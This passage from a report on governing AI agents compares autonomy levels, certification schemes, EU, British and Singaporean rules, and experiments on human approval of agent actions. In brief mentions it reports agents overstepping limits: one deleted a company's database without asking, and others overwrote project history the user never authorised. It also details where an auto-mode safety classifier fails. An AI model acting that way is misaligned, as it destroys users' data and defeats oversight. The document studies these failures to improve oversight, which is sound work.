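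The AIUC-1 certification suggests that some developers will accept close inspection in exchange for a mark they can advertise. A limit on autonomy is harder to advertise, and customers have less reason to demand such a limit when an agent's mistakes would mostly harm other people. In those cases, developers would probably apply for certification only if a law or regulator required it.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a more detailed certification scheme. Its "Trust Certificate" applies to one version of an agent and gives a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. The certificate covers the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the safety rules it must never break, the regulations that apply, and the agent's autonomy on a separate four-level scale. For example, an agent that checks for money laundering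 may flag suspicious transactions and file reports, but it may not approve loans and must never tell customers that it has reported them. Each higher level of autonomy requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark.

Tuan and Sanyal piloted their method of generating those scenarios in finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. Their tests, derived from a structured description of each industry and its rules, covered 48.3% of the regulations, compared with 33.1% for a common method that invents different kinds of customers. Their method's advantage over simply prompting a language model for tests was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Certification would still leave about half the requirements untested, and the pilot did not examine whether certified agents behave better in use.

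A certificate also has to stay accurate. Feng and colleagues would require renewal when the agent or its environment changes, but don't explain what happens to a running agent when its certificate lapses. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs certificates for agents that trade with one another, identifies the same gap in its own scheme, which still lacks formal procedures for emergency revocation and for what an agent may do while its certificate is suspended.

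Under *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, an agent earns a level of autonomy for a class of tasks by meeting evidence requirements. It loses that level automatically if its performance slips in repeated tests or records from real use, for instance after a model upgrade. That seems better suited to products that change every week, because the agent can continue at a lower level while someone investigates. But a lower level needs more human involvement, and if an agent loses permission to deploy code at midnight, nobody may be available to review its work until morning.

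*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certificates should apply to particular tasks. Permission to compare products should not include permission to buy them, and the standard should be stricter when an action is irreversible or involves a significant amount of money. A single limit on autonomy for the whole agent would either restrict harmless tasks unnecessarily or allow too much autonomy for the most dangerous one.

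### Risk tiers in TrustX ARC

TrustX ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues, combines the five user roles with twelve risk scores. An agent is low-risk if every score is 1, medium-risk if its highest score is 2, and high-risk if any score is 3. The tier therefore depends only on the agent's worst score, except that L5 agents go in the top tier whatever their scores. The published rule also uses the average score, with 1.5 as the boundary between low and medium, but the average never changes the tier. If every score is 1, the average is also 1, and an agent with one 2 and eleven 1s is medium-risk even though its average is only 1.08.

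Liu and colleagues give illustrative scores to seven types of agent, and rate four as high-risk, three as medium-risk and none as low-risk. The user's role has little effect on the tier in these examples. A tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is medium-risk because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. A system that only advises a human decision-maker, at L1 to L2, is high-risk because some systems of this type handle regulated data. Besides third-party validation, high-risk agents need controls such as continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may need approval from the company's board.

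Liu and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find the framework too restrictive. They mention the British health service's use of ambient voice technology, which they describe as both high-risk and very useful. They reply that developers who identify serious risks early can build suitable protections. This is a good reason to draw attention to the worst score, but a less persuasive one for putting an adviser with sensitive data in the same tier as an unsupervised robot, since the two need different protections. A separate checklist partly addresses this by using factors such as payments and personal data to select further controls, without affecting the tier.

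Liu and colleagues scored typical deployments rather than specific systems. They admit that assessors may interpret the dimensions differently, but they did not measure how often this happens. They recommend reassessing an agent whenever its abilities, tools or deployment change.

### Permission below capability

Companies often require capable employees to get approval for things they could do alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, where the researchers work. It rates what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what it is allowed to do from A1 to A5. The A rating, called the Allowed Autonomy Level, is unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A grades.

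| Allowed level | What the system may do | What people do | Capability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carry out one limited task when called | Call it for each task | C1: recognises patterns or reasons simply |
| A2, "instructions on" | Give advice | Decide and act | C2: helps people make decisions |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out tasks with several steps | Supervise | C3: plans, uses tools and completes defined tasks |
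| A4, "mind on" | Pursue open-ended goals, including through irreversible actions | Set goals and limits; handle exceptions | C4: plans and coordinates tools to reach a goal |
| A5, "mind off" | Run an operation within agreed policies | Set the policies beforehand | C5: runs and adapts a whole operation |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the highest autonomy level they can allow. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

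The level at which an agent is allowed to operate determines which controls it needs. At A3, for example, an action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some other way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled repository as reversible, but not commands that control a chemical process.

Two deployed systems are given less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out the cause and runs jobs to fill them. It is capable of C4 but operates at A3, because a faulty job could corrupt other systems that use the data. An employee approves the consequential actions, while the software keeps a permanent log and limits how many times the agent can repeat a loop. The other system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but only gives advice, at A2,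 because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is in a well.

Of the two systems, the more capable one also has more freedom. Its capability made this possible, but the decision depended mainly on whether people could check the output and reverse the actions. Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they give no error rates and did not compare either system's performance at different levels. The deployments are better evidence that reviewers can use the framework to make and explain a decision than that they chose the right level. Zheng and colleagues leave how consistently reviewers assign levels to future work.

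The capability-based limit causes a problem for simple agents. The calculator agent that does sums unattended would probably be C1, so it could have no more than A1 and would need a person to call it for each task. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system might have more freedom within a narrow scope, but their limit rules this out. Reviewers could treat the limit as a default and make exceptions for agents that can do very little harm.

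*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* warns that permissions may not hold. A C4 system at A2 therefore needs stronger technical limits than a C2 system at A2, because it could do much more if those limits failed. Since the allowed level is the same for both, reviewers should record the capability rating next to the allowed level and use the difference between the two to decide how thoroughly to test the limits.

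### Limiting what an autonomous agent can reach

Safin and Balta base their scheme on the trade-off between an agent's autonomy and its reach. Their "supertool" can change official records but acts only when a person tells it to. Their "autonomous monitor" works continuously without supervision but can only read. Both can be acceptable in regulated work, even though they are at opposite ends of the autonomy scale. Safin and Balta think technical and legal limits make an agent hardest to deploy when it makes binding changes alone, such as filing contracts.

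They offer six tactics for adjusting an agent's autonomy or reach:

| Tactic | What the developer does | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Adds a fixed stop for human review | A step needs review whatever the agent produces |
| Escalation | Makes the agent stop when it is unsure | Reliability varies and the system can detect doubtful cases |
| Multi-agent delegation | Gives a subtask to another agent instead of a person | The other agent can do it reliably without approval |
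| Tool provisioning | Adds or removes tools | The tools don't match the task |
| Tool fencing | Restricts a tool's targets or inputs | A necessary tool can do more than the task requires |
| Write staging | Saves a draft before the change becomes final | The agent would otherwise make a change that is hard to undo |

Delegation increases autonomy, while checkpoints and escalation reduce it. The last three tactics affect reach.

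One example is a service that matches projects with public funding. An agent converts each programme's eligibility criteria into executable rules without anyone approving each rule. The rules run in an isolated environment, so they cannot affect other systems. When applicants search for funding, they confirm their project details at a checkpoint, and the service tells them which programmes it can't determine their eligibility for.

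An applicant can correct the location of a project, but neither the checkpoint nor the escalation will reveal a faulty rule that excludes them from a programme with high confidence. Somebody would have to test the rules, perhaps on past applications with known outcomes.

Ratings of reversibility can also overstate how easily an action can be undone. Safin and Balta's other example is the system that sends incoming documents to the right office. They classify sending an email as easy to undo and note that recipients can correct mistakes. That is reasonable for a misdirected invoice, which the recipient can forward, but forwarding a document that contains private medical information doesn't undo the disclosure.

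The two examples show how to apply the tactics, but Safin and Balta report no measured outcomes for either. They describe the trade-off between autonomy and reach as qualitative and leave empirical validation to future work. A developer can use the tactics to redesign an agent but needs other evidence to decide whether the redesign is safe enough.

### A refund agent under two schemes

Suppose an online shop uses an agent that reads complaints, checks orders and sends refunds through an outside payment company. It can refund up to $100 on its own, but an employee must approve anything larger.

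To use TrustX ARC, the assessor first has to choose a user role. The customer makes the request and so is the user in Feng and colleagues' sense, but an employee gives the approvals. If the assessor treats the shop as the user, the agent is at L4. ARC's scoring guide assigns a 3 each for full authority to execute transactions and for access to third-party systems. On a plain reading, the refund agent scores 3 on both and is high-risk.

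However, Liu and colleagues give their own example of a transaction agent a 1 on both dimensions, even though they say such agents execute purchases and payments. They also give it a 1 for reversibility, meaning its actions are fully reversible, and rate it medium-risk overall. An assessor who followed that example could put the refund agent in the medium tier, which requires clear limits on its behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring, whereas one who followed the scoring guide would require third-party validation and reports to regulators.

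Under Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the agent is probably C3, because it can plan and use tools to complete a defined task. It can therefore operate at A3 or below. For refunds above $100, the employee's approval satisfies the A3 conditions. The agent pays smaller refunds without approval, and these may be difficult to recover, so the shop needs another way to limit the damage. If the shop decides the risk is still too high, it can move the agent to A2, where it recommends refunds and employees pay them.

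| | TrustX ARC | Allowed Autonomy Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | High-risk by the scoring guide; medium by the example | C3, operating at A3 or A2 |
| Deciding factor | The worst score | Whether the shop accepts the risk after mitigation |
| Main controls | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reporting and possibly board approval | Approval of large refunds, a limit on losses from small ones, and supervision |
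| Effect of lowering the $100 limit to $10 | Probably none | May make the risk acceptable at A3 |

ARC brings in people outside the team that built the agent, who may catch what the team has overlooked. Its tiers do not specify which refunds an employee should approve, and they do not take a lower payment limit into account. The Allowed Autonomy Levels cover both but leave the shop to judge its own risk. A small shop might reasonably start with the levels, because outside validation could cost more than the refunds it protects.

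If the agent moved to A2, it would still need limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also separates autonomy from permission, and allows limits on the value of what an agent may propose even when it cannot act. Such a limit would protect the shop if an employee approved an extremely large refund without reading the proposal.

At A3, the weakness is that the $100 rule doesn't limit the total the agent can pay. If a fault made the agent send 5,000 refunds of $90 overnight, the shop would lose $450,000 without the agent breaking the rule. The shop could use write staging, holding each refund as a draft for several hours, but this would help only if someone looked at the drafts before they became final. Tool fencing would be more dependable here. If the payment tool had a built-in limit of $2,000 a day, it would stop the same fault after 22 refunds.

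## Do laws and official guidance use autonomy levels or user roles?

The European Union's AI Act requires stricter human oversight for more autonomous systems, but it does not sort them into numbered levels. Britain's law on self-driving vehicles relies more directly on user roles, giving people different duties and immunities depending on their position in the vehicle. Singapore's government has published a scale for AI agents that draws on Feng and colleagues' roles, but companies don't have to use it.

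### How the EU AI Act treats autonomy

The AI Act defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" (Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* reproduces the full definition). The phrase helps determine which software the Act covers, but it doesn't rank that software by autonomy. A chatbot that waits for each request and an agent that runs unattended for hours can both be AI systems under this definition.

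The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models already cover agents, so the same rules apply to them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

Most duties under the AI Act depend on what a system is for. The Act divides AI systems into four risk categories (European Commission, 2026). According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a high-risk classification triggers the Act's core obligations, including human oversight. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas where a system's use can make it high-risk, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. AI that serves a safety function in certain regulated products can also be high-risk, and the provider's intended purpose is decisive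 there too.

An agent with little autonomy can therefore bring heavier duties than a highly autonomous one. A tool that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a recruiter directs it step by step. Voyager, the agent that plays Minecraft unattended, is in none of the listed areas. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database and the online shop's refund agent are probably outside them too, although both could do expensive damage. Other laws may still apply to these agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several, including the EU's rules on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability.

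It makes sense to start from the use because an applicant who is wrongly turned down loses the job whether a recruiter or an agent made the mistake, and because a developer can change an agent's autonomy with a single setting. But this approach is awkward for general-purpose agents. The developer may have no particular use in mind, and a customer may ask the same agent to write code and screen applicants on the same day.

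Autonomy matters more directly for the models that agents run on. The Commission says that a general-purpose model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as posing systemic risk, a designation that brings risk-management duties. One model can power agents at all of Feng and colleagues' levels, so a rating of the model itself must be closer to a measure of what it could do alone than to a user role.

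### Which EU rules apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow preparation at national level. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and a timeline from the European Commission give the main dates:

| Rules | Date of application |
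|---|---|
| Definitions, prohibited practices and AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, including telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the provider of a customer-service agent must already ensure that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, but the high-risk rules on human oversight are still a year away. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that the disclosure duty doesn't cover an agent that only interacts with other machines.

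The same July law weakened a more general duty. Organisations that provide or use AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. The earlier duty was a burden for small companies, but the change puts less pressure on employers to check that an employee who approves an agent's actions understands those actions.

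### What an overseer must be able to do

Once its use has made a system high-risk, its autonomy does affect the duties. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight, under which oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

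- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

Article 14 has no scale for deciding which oversight measures are commensurate, and Feng and colleagues' user roles could help to provide one. For example, an overseer who advises an L3 agent needs a way to give detailed feedback, while one who approves an L4 agent's actions needs to understand each request without having followed the work.

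A strict L5 agent, whose user has only an off-switch, would be hard to reconcile with the list in Article 14, which provides for overseers who can override or reverse a system's output. A developer might argue that an off-switch is proportionate in a particular case, but the switch would still have to leave the agent in a safe state.

The overseers must also be human, so an AI reviewer, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, could not replace them. A provider might still count such a reviewer among its built-in measures.

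The overseer also does not have to be the user. If a job applicant asks a recruitment agent for an interview, the applicant is the user in Feng and colleagues' sense, but the employer must have someone else oversee the agent.

As Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Feng and colleagues' framework nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's has an equivalent requirement. An agent is L4 if its user has the approver role, whether or not the user understands the requests. Under Article 26(2), an employer could not simply give that role to a junior employee who doesn't know how the agent ranks applicants, or to one who knows but has no power to halt the process.

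However, the requirement has a large gap because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who lets an agent manage their own savings therefore has no duty under Article 26(2) to be competent, and no employer to check their competence.

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. For most other high-risk uses, Article 14 does not set a number of overseers or a minimum time for them to respond.

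### A driver who is not driving

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses the time a person needs to take over, and it makes the human's role part of the definition of autonomy. A vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a watchful driver is therefore not autonomous in this sense, even if it does all the steering.

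When the government authorises a self-driving vehicle, it must specify one of two modes for each self-driving feature. One vehicle can have several features, as in the SAE standard. The authorisation must also make it possible to tell which feature, if any, is on at a given moment.

| | User-in-charge | No-user-in-charge |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the vehicle | Someone in a position to take control, but not controlling it | Possibly nobody, or only passengers |
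| Responsible for how it drives | The authorised self-driving entity | The authorised self-driving entity |
| Responsible for problems on the journey | The user, if the vehicle properly hands back control | A licensed operator |

The authorisation scheme must designate an authorised self-driving entity for every vehicle. This company or other body has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally, and must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

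Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is on. For example, the user is not criminally liable if the car runs a red light. For other purposes, the law treats the user as the driver.

The immunity doesn't cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so someone who is too drunk to drive or has no licence could still be committing an offence while the car drives itself. A person in this role must be able to perform it, and existing traffic law already sets the test for that.

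A user who moves to the back seat is still legally the user-in-charge until somebody else takes over or the feature is off. Users-in-charge remain responsible for unpaid tolls, and they lose their immunity if they deliberately tamper with the equipment so that the feature works where it shouldn't.

Control returns to the user through a "transition demand", a message telling them to take over by the end of a set period. For vehicles that must be able to issue one, the government has to set requirements that aim to ensure that:

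1. Anyone who might legally be the user can perceive the demand, including users with disabilities.
2. The user has enough time to prepare and take control.
3. The vehicle drives safely and legally in the meantime.
4. A further signal tells the user when the period ends.
5. The vehicle copes safely if the user doesn't take over.

The user's immunity normally ends with the transition period, but it continues if the vehicle then breaks the law because it failed to meet the fifth requirement. Designers must therefore plan for users who fail to respond. A user who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period hadn't ended, unless they are relying on a failure under the fifth requirement. That could be difficult without good records from the vehicle.

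If there is no user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi, nobody on board has to supervise the journey or be ready to drive. The Act allows the government to license operators who have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Like the self-driving entity, an operator must be reputable, financially sound and competent.

Much of the scheme is not yet in operation. The official text, updated to 11 June 2026, still marked the rules on authorising vehicles as not in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* warns that many liability details still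 depend on future regulations. The Act is a carefully designed example, but there is little experience of how well it works.

### Would the same approach work for AI agents?

*Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes a preliminary "autonomy taxonomy" for AI agents to help structure discussion of who should be liable when one causes harm. It uses the British Act as a case study. The paper is mainly concerned with tort, the law of compensation for wrongs, whereas the Act gives the user-in-charge immunity from criminal offences. That immunity doesn't settle who should compensate an injured pedestrian.

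In both areas, however, a person may be nominally in charge of a machine without having had a fair chance to prevent what it did. The British solution connects responsibility with a realistic opportunity to act, and parts of it would transfer well to agents.

The online shop's refund agent asks an employee to approve refunds above $100. Under the British model, the employee would have to be qualified for the job, able to notice and understand each request, and given enough time to check the order. If nobody answered, the agent would hold the refund. The employee would be responsible for a careless approval, but not for the thousands of smaller refunds that the agent sent without asking.

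The analogy with driving is weaker partly because drivers need a licence and are held to a familiar benchmark, the careful and competent driver. No similar licence or benchmark exists for approving database commands or legal documents, and the skills needed vary with the task.

Agents may also have no safe way to hand back control. A car can often slow down and stop, and the British requirements give its user time to prepare to take over. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database without asking anyone. Under the British approach, the user would not have been blamed for failing to take over, because the agent made no transition demand. That seems fair, but it would not have prevented the loss of the data.

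Responsibility for an agent is also harder to assign to one company. Each authorised vehicle must have a single self-driving entity. At PocketOS, the agent's software, its model and the database's hosting came from three companies. A law could make one of them answer for the whole agent, but that company might have little control over the other parts, and the customer could change the agent's tools or permissions at any time.

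The fourth difference is supervision. A user-in-charge doesn't need to monitor the car, and if someone has to watch it so they can intervene, the car isn't driving autonomously. Many agents fall between being supervised and unsupervised, because their users can do other things but have to catch mistakes when the agent asks for approval.

The British definition suggests asking, in such cases, whether the agent is safe only when somebody is watching it. If so, the developer should not present it as able to run alone, and needs to give the person watching enough information and control to supervise it. If the agent is safe without supervision, it is reasonable to hold the company behind it responsible for what it does. This test is a better guide to responsibility than the number of approval prompts, because a developer can add prompts without making anyone better able to answer them.

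From 7 January 2027, Britain will also restrict how companies describe their vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The rules are apparently meant to clearly distinguish self-driving systems from those that only assist a driver. A similar rule for agents could stop a company from advertising a product as hands-off while its terms of service make the customer responsible for checking everything.

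### Singapore's scale for AI agents

Singapore launched its guidance on agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

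The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It cites Feng and colleagues and describes four levels of human involvement:

| IMDA's level | When a human must approve | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | Operator, or an approver who approves everything |
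| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps; the human can also take over at any time | Collaborator |
| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures | Approver |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the work later | Observer |

IMDA's scale has no consultant role, so an L3 agent that leads the work and asks for advice has no obvious place in it. The lowest level also differs, because IMDA's operator approves every action, even when the agent made the plan, whereas Feng and colleagues' operator makes the plan. IMDA's scale is simpler to apply because it is based mainly on counting approvals, but it shows less about who is directing the work.

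IMDA judges an agent's autonomy by its instructions as well as by human involvement, since an agent that follows a detailed procedure has fewer decisions to make than one that uses its own judgement. It treats autonomy separately from "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. The unsupervised calculator agent would have high autonomy but a tiny action-space. In IMDA's list of risk factors, autonomy affects how likely something is to go wrong, while access to sensitive data, the scope of the agent's actions and their reversibility affect how bad the result would be.

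The framework recommends human approval for actions that are irreversible, unusual or high-stakes, but it does not attach a fixed set of safeguards to each of its four levels. It includes examples of companies that have created their own tiers. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

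| Dayos's tier | Share of requests | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Resetting a password | The agent proposes and the person who asked confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Correcting a link between two systems | The agent diagnoses the problem; a qualified engineer approves the fix |
| 3 | 10% | Changing security settings | Humans do the work |

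Dayos asked beforehand whether human review was feasible. This third question is valuable because most schemes for choosing an autonomy level start from the agent or the task and assume that a human can do the rest. Dayos's tiers also match people to roles, because an employee can confirm that a new password works but only an engineer can judge a technical fix. The case study reports that the system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so it can't show that the tiers made the agent safer.

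The pharmaceutical company MSD has five levels of agency for its agents, which reflect permissions and data as well as human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at higher levels may need a review of their technical architecture. Before enabling the highest levels, MSD is adding software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, which is sensible for agents that may act too quickly for a person to stop.

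IMDA gives more attention to overseers' abilities than Feng and colleagues do. It recommends that organisations train overseers to recognise common failures and ensure they have enough expertise in the subject. It gives the example of people who use agents to write software but may lack the engineering knowledge to tell whether the code is robust. IMDA also recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk. Tencent's coding agent, for instance, explains complex commands in plain language before asking the user to approve them.

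IMDA also says organisations should check whether oversight is working by measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without thinking or that the agent rarely makes mistakes, so an organisation would need to compare the rate with the number of errors reviewers missed. If no reviewer is available, IMDA recommends blocking the agent's action by default. Britain similarly requires a vehicle to cope when its user doesn't respond.

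### Levels in non-government guidance

The most detailed scale among the US documents is in the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which Madkour, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in February 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the scale has six levels, from L0, where a human has direct control, to L5, where users are observers. Agents at L4 and L5 need stronger oversight, including emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions that depend on a person's role.

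This is close to the proportional governance Feng and colleagues have in mind, because the level itself triggers specific safeguards. But like Singapore's framework, it is guidance rather than law. Its lowest level also falls outside Feng and colleagues' scale, which starts at L1 because it covers only systems that already count as agents.

The Berkeley profile, by Madkour and colleagues, says users should set clear objectives, review approval requests and act as auditors who help to improve oversight. It also recognises that agents may work too fast for direct human review, or come to know more about a task than the people overseeing them. It therefore recommends automated monitoring for routine actions, human review for anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and senior committees for the most critical issues. This makes better use of people's limited attention, but it depends on the automated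 monitoring correctly identifying which cases need human review.

Berkeley's profile extends the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to systems that plan over many steps and act with less human oversight. The levels are part of Berkeley's guidance, so a company can't treat an L4 or L5 rating as a NIST classification.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, classifies agents by role (the agent's function, not the user's role), autonomy, authority, predictability and operating context. IMDA cites the paper when it distinguishes what an agent may do from how freely it may decide.

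The Forum compares an agent to a new employee who earns permissions by performing well. An organisation would test the agent on cases with known answers, then run it with a human involved, and expand its autonomy only after it had proved reliable. This is a reasonable way to introduce an agent, but the comparison leaves out the supervisor's skill. An agent can perform well for months because a skilled employee corrects it, and that record would be poor evidence for giving it more autonomy under someone less skilled.

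Madkour and colleagues recommend that businesses require suppliers to disclose an agent's autonomy level before purchase. They also acknowledge that autonomy scales vary widely and that people apply them inconsistently. If an agent plans its own work but asks before every action, its supplier could truthfully put it at the lowest of IMDA's levels, while Feng and colleagues might call it L4. A buyer would need to know which scale the supplier used and what the buyer's own staff would have to do.

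## Can people do what the approver and observer roles ask of them?

An approver has to read each request, work out what the action would do and refuse the harmful ones. An observer has to notice that something is going wrong and stop the agent in time. Experiments suggest that people often perform these roles badly, though their performance depends on what they see and how often they have to decide.

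### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

The problem predates AI agents, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. As the machine improves, the operator gets less practice and has fewer events to react to, so the operator's remaining work gets harder.

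Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge reported that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Having the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A permission prompt has the same weakness, since a click shows only that somebody responded.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing before they can take it over. Some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A user who comes back from other work to find an agent waiting for approval hasn't had that preparation. And if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they have no good way to tell which of those decisions are wrong.

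Later researchers distinguished automation complacency, where people watch a system less closely once it has worked well for a while, from automation bias, where they accept its suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies both ideas to AI agents and argues that formal descriptions of the user's role leave out the mental work it involves. An approver has to judge each step as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done, usually while trying to finish their own work.

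Agents also cause approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it may do little about complacency, which comes from the machine's good record.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of human approval. A research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran either way.

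The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The classifier that replaces the user's review in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers stopped 943 commands, so adding a person to the classifier raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

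About 17% of testers refused a dangerous command early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Fatigue also cannot be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session.

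The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk would probably take more care. Each person saw only one swapped prompt, which is too little to judge how any individual performs over months or whether people become more careful after a bad experience. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a change to its own product. But even if developers refused commands three times as often on their own projects, they would still refuse only about 41% of them. The study may also overestimate how well people do, because its commands were clearly dangerous and real ones often look routine.

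The classifier's 89% also warrants caution. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous while helping an employee. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

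Users know better than any classifier what they meant by a request, so this knowledge should be an attentive user's greatest contribution. The testers had little of it because the projects weren't theirs, so the gain of 0.6 percentage points may understate the value of review by a careful project owner. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, which makes most sense if such reviews are rare and look different from the prompts that people click through all day.

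### What an approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but users who review each request carefully would also reject few of them when most are safe.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of which are dangerous. A careful user refuses those two and 28 harmless requests that they don't want. A careless user approves both dangerous requests and refuses 30 harmless ones. Both users approve 97% of requests. To tell them apart, an organisation would have to plant errors, as in the experiment, or look at the harm that followed.

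Anthropic also examined harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are more relevant than the approval rate, but an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

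Many users have partly given up the approver role. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An agent designed with an approval step can therefore take most relevant actions without the approver seeing them.

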